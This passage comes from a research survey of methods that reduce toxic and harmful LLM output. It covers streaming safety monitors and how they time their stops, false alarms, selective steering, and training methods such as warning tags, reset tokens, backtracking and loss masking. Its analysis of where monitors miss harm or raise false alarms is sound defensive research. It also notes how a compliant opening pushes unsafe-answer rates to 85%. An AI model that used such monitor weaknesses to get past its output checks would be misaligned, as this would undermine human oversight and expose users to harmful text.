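The monitor roughly matched the full-text detectors, and beat them at the largest size. On average, it stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens. Training on partial text clearly matters, since detectors trained on whole answers did much worse on unfinished ones, mainly by raising too many false alarms.

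The 18% is less surprising given the dataset. Harmful answers averaged about 416 words, so the monitor typically had about 75 words to judge from. Nearly half of the sentences in these answers were harmful, and the harmful words were spread fairly evenly throughout. The monitor also had the prompt. Using only the prompt, and labeling an answer harmful whenever its prompt was harmful, would give the right label for 79% of the dataset.

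The high scores also did not carry over to other data. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the monitor on three outside datasets in *NExT-Guard*, and its F1 for harmful answers was between 60 and 83, compared with 97 on its own dataset.

Waiting for several flagged tokens works poorly for toxicity because an insult can be as short as "clueless clown". Dangerous instructions take many sentences, so a monitor can wait for several suspicious words and still prevent most of the harm. Raising k, the number of flagged tokens needed to trigger an alarm, from 1 to 10 increased the share of correct alarms from about 84% to 98%, but with k = 10 most insults would be complete before the monitor reacted.

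*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds tokens in a buffer until they form a complete sentence. A monitor then checks that sentence, together with everything before it, before the user sees it. The model writes the next sentence during the check. The user waits a little for the first sentence but never sees an unchecked one, so the system can block even a two-word insult if the monitor detects it.

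On average across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones, but results varied widely. On WildGuardTest, it caught 88.7% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless ones. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a monitor that checks every token, caught 52.8% and wrongly flagged 4.0% on the same benchmark. On Safe-RLHF, SentGuard caught 98.3% of harmful answers but wrongly flagged 15.2% of harmless ones.

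False alarms are hard to avoid in streaming because every check can produce one. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sentences and its errors are independent, it will stop 9.5% of harmless 20-sentence answers. A monitor that checks every token needs a far lower error rate per check. SentGuard's training data covers eight categories of harm, and Yu and colleagues report overall results, so its performance on insults alone is unknown.

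### Stopping at the harm or before it

Most streaming monitors try to detect the point where a text has become harmful. StreamGuard, introduced in *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka et al., 2026), forecasts harm instead. For each training prefix, Kavumba and colleagues sampled 16 continuations, four from each of four Llama and Qwen models, scored them with a safety classifier, and trained StreamGuard to predict the average score. This average directly estimates the prefix's risk, but for a mixture of models rather than the one whose answers the monitor will check.

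StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream, two monitors with about 8 billion parameters each, were compared on 813 harmful answers in which annotators had marked the first harmful sentence or passage.

| Result | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the end of the marked passage | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Stopped later | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Never stopped | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Harmless answers wrongly flagged, separate test | 4.5% | 4.6% |

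The improvement is modest, and the timing measure doesn't penalize stopping too early. It counts any stop before the end of the marked passage as on time, so a monitor that stopped every answer at the first word would score 100%. The separate test of harmless answers shows that StreamGuard doesn't do this, but neither test shows whether it stopped the 813 answers just before the harm or long before it.

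StreamGuard's timing also depended on which models generated the sampled continuations. It stopped 93.8% of the answers on time with a Llama model alone and 85.9% with a Qwen model alone. The risk of a prefix depends on which model continues it, so a forecast learned from one set of models may be too high or too low for another.

To study stops that come too early, Fang and colleagues had people mark the first harmful token in 300 answers where the harmful part was easy to locate. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop well before that token. Fang and colleagues' own system, NExT-Guard, stopped close to it. NExT-Guard takes a safety classifier meant for complete texts and uses a sparse autoencoder to break the classifier's internal state into many separate features. It then tracks the features, typically 32, that best distinguish harmful examples from safe ones.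 This method doesn't require training on labelled tokens.

Fang and colleagues interpret the early stops as a fault and suspect that the rival monitors react to isolated keywords. StreamGuard, however, is meant to stop text before the harm appears. The 300 answers can't show whether the early stops were justified, because all of them became harmful, so every early stop prevented harm. That depends on how often the same prefix would have led to a harmless answer. In the coach example, a stop at "called the referee" comes two words before the insult. The risk there is 60%, so four in ten sentences stopped at that point would have ended harmlessly. Researchers could measure this rate by sampling new continuations from each monitor's stopping points. A monitor has forecast well if most of these continuations turn out harmful, and has stopped too readily if few do.

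NExT-Guard also had the highest average F1 on harmful answers, 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best rival streaming monitor. Nearly all of the lead came from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and the best rival scored 63.7. It scored about the same as the rivals on Aegis 2.0 and lower than them on BeaverTails.

Neither study examines toxicity separately. Forecasting could be more useful for toxicity than for dangerous instructions, because a short insult leaves little time to react once it has begun. It could also cause more false alarms, since an angry sentence often ends without abuse.

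### A running total that cannot fall

TRACE, a system from October 2026, combines a monitor with selective steering. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train a small network that reads the model's internal state at each token and outputs a number qᵢ between 0 and 1. The running risk after t tokens is

Rₜ = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₜ).

Each new factor is at most 1, so the product can only shrink or stay the same, and the running risk can never fall. True prefix risk can. Suppose the coach sentence takes a friendly turn and continues "called the referee over to thank him". With invented numbers, the two measures might develop like this:

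| Latest word | True prefix risk | qᵢ | TRACE's running risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| called | 45% | 0.30 | 30% |
| the | 48% | 0.02 | 31% |
| referee | 60% | 0.20 | 45% |
| over | 8% | 0.01 | 46% |
| to | 6% | 0.01 | 46% |
| thank | 1% | 0 | 46% |
| him | 1% | 0 | 46% |

By the end, the sentence is almost certainly harmless, but the running risk is still just below the usual 50% stopping threshold, so one more ambiguous word would stop generation.

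The formula suits a different question, whether something harmful has already appeared. If qᵢ were the probability that the first harmful token comes at position i, given that none came earlier, then Rₜ would be the probability of at least one harmful token so far. Rₜ couldn't fall, because later polite text doesn't remove an earlier insult. This is the same calculation as in the exposure model. But the training labels apply only to whole answers, so nothing ties qᵢ to the position where harm begins. Garg and colleagues warn that crossing the threshold doesn't identify that position.

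Because the running risk can only grow, long answers are also more likely to be wrongly flagged. If qᵢ were 0.001 at every token, the risk would pass 50% after 693 tokens, even if no single word were suspicious. The network can learn to keep qᵢ much lower, and it mostly does. In six tests with three models, TRACE wrongly flagged between 2.7% and 8.1% of harmless answers. In five of those tests, its F1 was higher than that of Kelp, an earlier monitor that also reads internal states. On S-Eval, one of the two datasets, most of TRACE's false alarms came from the longest fifth of the answers. Most of Kelp's did too, so the formula may not be the main cause.

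To steer, TRACE sorts each token's internal state into one of 800 learned patterns, without using the running risk. If harmful answers contain that pattern more often than average, TRACE shifts the state towards the nearest pattern that is typical of safe answers. Garg and colleagues measured how often harmful requests still succeeded and how often the model refused requests that it had originally answered safely or declined.

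| Qwen3 8B on WildGuard | Harmful requests that succeeded | Refusals where the original answer was safe |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 87.3% | 24.8% |
| TRACE | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| Pushing every state towards refusal | 0% | 96.5% |

In all six tests, TRACE changed the refusal rate on safe answers by at most 1.2 percentage points, which supports selective steering. But it edited about 11% of the tokens in safe answers to WildGuard prompts, which may have changed their wording. In three of the six tests, the steered text failed to meet one of the limits that Garg and colleagues had set on quality and side effects, and they caution that some of the drop in harmful answers may come from degraded text.

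Both datasets consist mainly of requests for harmful help, so the results provide little evidence about insults. The running total also can't show when a text recovers from a hostile beginning, and research on toxicity accumulation needs to measure whether models recover in this way. A scorer trained to predict the outcome from each prefix separately, like those of Mudgal and colleagues and Kavumba and colleagues, can show such a recovery.

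## Training models to allow for a toxic prefix

Training can change a language model's weights so that a toxic prefix is less likely to lead to toxic text, whereas monitors and steering methods leave the weights unchanged. CMD did this by training a model to write a cleaned version of the prompt first. Other methods label the training text, train the model to recover from a toxic start, or change what it learns from toxic passages.

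### Labels in the training text

A model that trains on text marked as toxic or non-toxic learns what tends to follow each mark. The developer supplies the non-toxic mark with the prompt to get clean output. If the model has learned the marks perfectly, this has the same effect as multiplying each token's probability by V, as described in the previous section. In the invented coach example, that cut the probability of "clueless" from 50% to 7%.

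The first test on RealToxicityPrompts fell far short of this ideal. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents, each preceded by a token labeling it toxic or non-toxic. They trained other copies on only non-toxic or only toxic documents, without the tokens. The table gives toxicity probabilities.

| Extra training | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
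| None | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Marked text, non-toxic mark at use | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Non-toxic text only | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Toxic text only | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Training on non-toxic text made the model less toxic both with and without prompts, but the reduction was smallest after toxic prompts. If every prompt in a group carried the same risk, the share of toxic samples would have fallen by 76% without a prompt, 60% after non-toxic prompts and 57% after toxic ones. Non-toxic prompts also lowered the toxicity probability of the copy trained on toxic text, from 0.93 to 0.77.

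The marks barely helped even without a prompt, so toxic prompts can't fully explain the failure, but they probably made it worse. A document that opens with abuse usually carries the toxic mark, so the model has few training examples in which an insult follows a non-toxic mark.

Labels worked much better when used from the start of training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. They scored every sentence with Detoxify and put a "good" or "bad" label before it. Prompted with only the "good" label, the model wrote texts of up to 128 tokens with an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without labels.

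Korbak and colleagues found that marking individual sentences worked substantially better than marking whole documents, probably because many documents mix clean and toxic sentences. With sentence-level marks, the model trains on many examples of a clean sentence following a toxic one, which is what it must produce after a toxic prefix.

The benefit extended to prompts meant to provoke offensive text, which Korbak and colleagues had another language model write over ten rounds of search. The labelled model's replies were up to ten times less toxic than the standard model's, but they grew more toxic as the search went on, with no clear sign of levelling off. The labelled model also predicted the last word of a passage slightly more accurately than the standard model, though its text was less varied.

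Several differences could explain why this test succeeded and the 2020 one didn't. Korbak and colleagues labelled 13 times as many documents, marked individual sentences, and used the marks from the start of training. Their evaluation was also more favourable, because the same classifier, Detoxify, assigned the marks and scored the output, and the main result is for text generated without a prompt.

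They tested the effect of timing by training a model normally on the first 50% or 90% of the data and adding marks only to the rest. Neither version matched the model trained with marks throughout, and the 90% version did worse than the 50% version. However, both versions had marks introduced later and also had fewer of them. Separating these two effects would require a model trained with marks only in the first half of its training.

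### A warning mark that the model predicts

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a warning tag to steer models away from unsafe text. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and inserted the tag into unsafe passages, at random positions making up 5% of the length. Safe passages never contained the tag. During generation, the system checks how likely the tag is to follow each candidate token, discards the half of the candidates where it is most likely, and continues with the most probable of the rest.

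For an ideal model, and before it has written much text, the tag's probability is roughly

P(tag next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 × P(passage is unsafe | text so far).

If a passage has a 60% chance of being unsafe given the text so far, the tag should have a probability of about 3%. Since tags also appear near the beginning of passages that only later become unsafe, this probability is partly a forecast, much like prefix risk. But in training, 20 tokens of unsafe text would contain no tag only about 36% of the time, so a long stretch without tags is evidence that a passage is safe. The model may therefore underestimate the risk of text that the system has steered away from tags.

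Maini and colleagues measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, not how toxic the models' wording was. They tested the models after a further round of training on school maths, because such harmless training can undo a model's safety training.

| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
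| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning tags | 8.4% |

Removing unsafe text made the model slightly more likely to help with harmful requests, but in the 2020 test, further training on clean text made GPT-2 less toxic. These results are compatible because a model can lack training in refusing requests and still rarely produce insults.

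When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only during instruction tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining text. This agrees with the earlier finding about timing, but timing may not explain the whole difference. The model without early tags had standard pretraining, so it apparently also lacked the rewritten passages, refusals and moral lessons, which on their own had lowered the rate to 20%.

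### Practising recovery

Labels are meant to prevent toxic text, but a model can also be trained to detect when it has started badly and start again. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models a reset token. When a model generates this token, the system hides the earlier part of the response from the user, and the model begins a new answer.

Training begins with a prompt x, a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻. A safety classifier finds an opening of y⁻ that is already unsafe, and the model learns by minimising

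L = −log P(reset, y⁺ | x, opening of y⁻) − log P(y⁺ | x).

The first term rewards the model for resetting and then answering safely after an unsafe opening. The second is ordinary training on the safe answer. Neither term rewards it for writing the unsafe opening.

On its own, this had little effect, because the models reset on at most 2.4% of the safety prompts. Zhang and colleagues then added preference tuning. They ranked an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer above the full unsafe answer, and a safe answer above one that started safely, reset and turned unsafe. After this, the models reset on 50% to 61% of the prompts. The table compares their share of unsafe answers with that of models tuned on the same data without resets.

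| Test | Llama 3 8B, standard | Llama 3 8B, with reset | Gemma 2 2B, standard | Gemma 2 2B, with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token at each step | 5.2% | 1.5% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 14.4% | 2.8% | 25.2% | 7.6% |
| At least one unsafe answer in ten | 66% | 16% | over 80% | 39% |
| Answer already begun in a compliant tone | 85.0% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 11.6% |

The last row shows how strongly a tuned model can depend on its prefix. A few agreeable words at the start of the answer raised the standard Llama model's rate of unsafe answers from about 5% to 85%. Those words weren't toxic, so this isn't a case of toxic text leading to more toxic text. The model seems to continue with the kind of answer suggested by the opening words.

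The discarded text also stays in the prefix while the model writes its second answer, yet that answer is nearly always safe. Harmful text in the prefix therefore doesn't have to lead to more harmful text if the model has been trained in what to do after a reset.

On the safety prompts, resets made users wait about a second longer for the first word they could keep and reduced the useful tokens delivered per second by about 12%. Some of this slowdown was unnecessary, because the models sometimes reset after a safe opening. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of the slowdown at a similar level of safety, and the models almost never reset on ordinary tasks. On a general test of helpfulness, the Llama model's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and the Gemma model's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

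### Removing only the bad passage

A full reset wastes good text when a long answer contains one insult. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trains models to repair the passage. The model writes a backtrack token that names the type of violation, copies the offending words, writes a replace token and a milder version, and then continues. If a six-token insult follows 400 good tokens, a reset discards all 406, while BSAFE generates six tokens to copy the insult, the backtrack and replace tokens, and a few more for the replacement.

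Sel and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions and answers in which a helpful answer turns harmful or toxic, along with safe replacements. They tested four models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on 100 answers that started well and broke off just after a toxic passage began. The base models continued unsafely in 76% to 83% of cases, the instruction-tuned models in 52% to 69%, and the models trained with BSAFE in 6% to 9%. On 300 prompts from a separate set of harmful requests, the rate was 61% to 77% for the instruction-tuned models and 5% to 6% for those trained with BSAFE.

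The rates of 52% to 69% are some of the most direct evidence that instruction-tuned models tend to continue toxic text in their own answers. Instruction tuning lowered the rate only slightly. Measuring how much the toxic words added would also require the rate for the same answers cut off just before those words. The test also somewhat favours BSAFE, because the test examples resemble the training data.

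Training on this kind of data also lowered answer quality, which the safety figures don't measure. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained on such data with an ordinary instruction-tuned one, and a stronger model preferred the first model's answers only 28% of the time. They attribute this to generic, low-quality example answers. For their own examples, they take a good answer written by the model they are training and insert a harmful passage. The model learns to remove the passage and continue with the original text. With this data, the preference was close to even, at 49.4% to 50.6%.

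They also simplified the repair. The model outputs the type of violation and then a token meaning "go back by X tokens", without copying any text. The software removes those X tokens from the user's view but keeps them in the model's prefix.

After training on the examples, the model practises on its own answers while a language model acts as critic and assigns rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
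| Safe answer, no rewind | +1 |
| Violation, no rewind | −1 |
| Rewind of a real violation, followed by safe and useful text | +1 |
| Rewind of a real violation, followed by unsafe or poor text | −0.2 |
| Rewind of harmless text | −0.5 |

These numbers determine when the model should rewind. Suppose that a passage has a probability v of being a violation, the rest of the answer is safe, and repairs always succeed. Rewinding then earns an average reward of v − 0.5(1 − v), and carrying on earns (1 − v) − v, so rewinding is better when v is above 3/7, or about 43%. A repaired answer also earns the same reward as one that was clean from the beginning, which gives the model little incentive to avoid the insult, except that a repair might fail.

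Sel and colleagues tested five models of up to 9 billion parameters with harmful text inserted in the middle of an answer. Ordinary instruction-tuned models produced harmful output in 68–81% of cases, and adding reinforcement learning without rewinds reduced this only to 61–72%. Training on the examples alone reduced it to 3–6%. Adding the practice with rewards gave 3–7%, so the examples seem to account for almost all of the improvement on this test.

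The same instruction-tuned models produced harmful output for 24% to 28% of harmful requests when no text was inserted. Inserted text therefore seems to raise the rate considerably, though the two tests used different sets of prompts.

### Learning from toxic text without imitating it

A model that has never trained on toxic text may fail to recognise it in a prompt. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, propose a method called SLUNG that keeps toxic sentences in the training text but changes what the model learns from them. Normally, each token contributes a loss of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave it, so training makes the token more likely. SLUNG treats the tokens of toxic sentences in one of two ways:

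- Masking sets their loss to 0, so the model never learns to write them.
- Unlikelihood training sets their loss to −log(1 − p), which makes them less likely.

Under either version, toxic tokens stay in the prefix when the model predicts the harmless tokens that follow. Suppose that one word in ten after a hostile sentence is toxic. Ordinary training teaches the model to give toxic words a 10% probability there. With masking, only the other nine words count toward the loss, so the best-fitting predictions give toxic words zero probability. In principle, masking therefore trains a model to continue a toxic prefix harmlessly.

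The experiment started with OLMo 1B, a small open base model trained on text its developers had filtered for toxicity. Wang and colleagues repeated the last four billion tokens of its training, with toxic Reddit documents replacing about 5% of the text. They then had each model continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, always choosing the most likely next token.

Ordinary training on the Reddit documents made the model considerably more toxic. SLUNG avoided most of that increase, but the original OLMo, which was trained without Reddit documents, was still the least toxic. Both SLUNG versions were better at recognising toxic comments than the original and the model with ordinary training. These rankings held after instruction tuning. SLUNG therefore makes toxic training text safer to use, but the experiment doesn't show that it reduces a model's existing toxicity. It is also unclear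 whether SLUNG helps more after toxic prompts, as the argument about masking implies, because the main result averages over all prompts.

Masking did not measurably reduce fluency. Perplexity on harmless Reddit text was 17.1 with masking, 17.4 with ordinary training and 17.9 with unlikelihood training, which probably also discouraged some harmless words typical of Reddit. Korbak and colleagues found a starker trade-off, in which unlikelihood training gave by far the lowest toxicity after hostile prompts but made the model very poor at predicting the last word of a passage.

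### Rewriting the training text

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrite the toxic passages before training. A language model paraphrases each text under an instruction to keep its meaning. At every step, the system compares this model's next-token probabilities with those of a small model trained on hate speech. From the size of the disagreement, δ, it calculates

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)).

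It then lowers the scores of the tokens that the hate-speech model rates highest relative to the paraphrasing model. The value of α determines how many tokens this affects and how far their scores fall. α is 0.41 when the disagreement is 1 and 0.71 when it is 10.

The system writes several versions at different temperatures and picks the one with the highest value of

λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original.

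With λ = 0.5, a version with toxicity 0.15 and similarity 0.90 scores 0.875, while a less toxic but less faithful version with toxicity 0.05 and similarity 0.70 scores 0.825.

After training on the rewritten texts, GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability on ToxiGen prompts fell from 0.42 to 0.18. If all prompts carried the same risk, the share of toxic samples would have dropped from about 2.2% to 0.8%. That cut of roughly 63% is close to what Gehman and colleagues achieved by training the smaller GPT-2 on non-toxic documents.

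Shao and colleagues trained finished models further on rewritten hate speech. They present this as removing toxicity at its source, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model learned from a rewritten corpus from the start. They also used Detoxify both to help choose the rewritten texts and to score the models, so the test is partly circular. ToxiGen's prompts include toxic statements, so the reduction does apply after hostile text, but the overall figures don't show whether it differs from the effect after harmless prompts.

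### Which methods address the prefix itself

| Method | After toxic or harmful text | After harmless prompts or none | Fluency and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks added late | Almost no change | Slightly less toxic | Perplexity still reasonable |
| Marks throughout pretraining | Up to 10 times less toxic | About 13 times less toxic | Prediction kept, less variety |
| Further training on non-toxic text | Clearly less toxic | Larger proportional drop | Perplexity still reasonable |
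| Resets and rewinds | Very large drop in unsafe output | Resets almost never occur on ordinary tasks | Depends heavily on the examples |
| SLUNG with masking | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Perplexity unaffected |
| Rewritten text | Less toxic on ToxiGen | Not reported separately | Selection favours the original meaning |

Only resets and rewinds train the model specifically on what to do after a bad start, and they show by far the largest gains there. Their figures aren't comparable with the others, because a judge model or safety classifier decided whether the output was unsafe, and most of the tests involved harmful requests. The partly toxic answers in BSAFE come closest to a test of accumulation. Sentence marks and masking could also help specifically with toxic prefixes, because both give the model practice at writing clean text after toxic text, but the published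 results mostly show a general reduction in toxicity.

### Opening phrases in reasoning models

Developers usually delete stock openings, such as "Certainly! Here's a revised, well-reasoned...", from their training examples. Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026), in *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, tested whether keeping them could make reasoning models safer. They trained three models on 1,000 safety examples, adding one of five such openings to none, a quarter, half or all of the examples. They trained separate copies of the models in the same way on factual questions. The table compares models trained without the openings to models trained with an opening on every example. The safety column shows the average result across four benchmarks, and the factual column shows results on multiple-choice questions.

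| Model | Safe answers, no phrases | Safe answers, phrases in all | Correct facts, no phrases | Correct facts, phrases in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 8B | 61.3% | 65.4% | 56.5% | 47.5% |
| R1 7B | 57.4% | 59.7% | 43.5% | 39.0% |
| R1 1.5B | 46.0% | 46.9% | 31.5% | 23.5% |

The safety gains are small. With about 200 prompts per benchmark, an average gain of two points could easily be due to chance, and even the four-point gain is uncertain. The loss of factual accuracy is larger, though on open questions the 7B model improved from 20% to 23.5%.

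Zhang and colleagues found that an agreeable opening made answers far more dangerous. Tomar and colleagues' training could have the opposite effect because its safety examples always paired such phrases with safe answers, so the models could learn to associate the phrases with safety. They describe the phrases as openings of the answer, but their formula attaches them to the user's prompt, so it is unclear where the phrases were placed.

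Their explanation is that the models predict these words poorly, so the words produce large changes to the weights. In the safety examples, "Certainly" had an average loss of 9.2, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 10,000. A model learning to write five fixed phrases should soon predict them well, so a loss that stays this high suggests the models weren't learning to write them.
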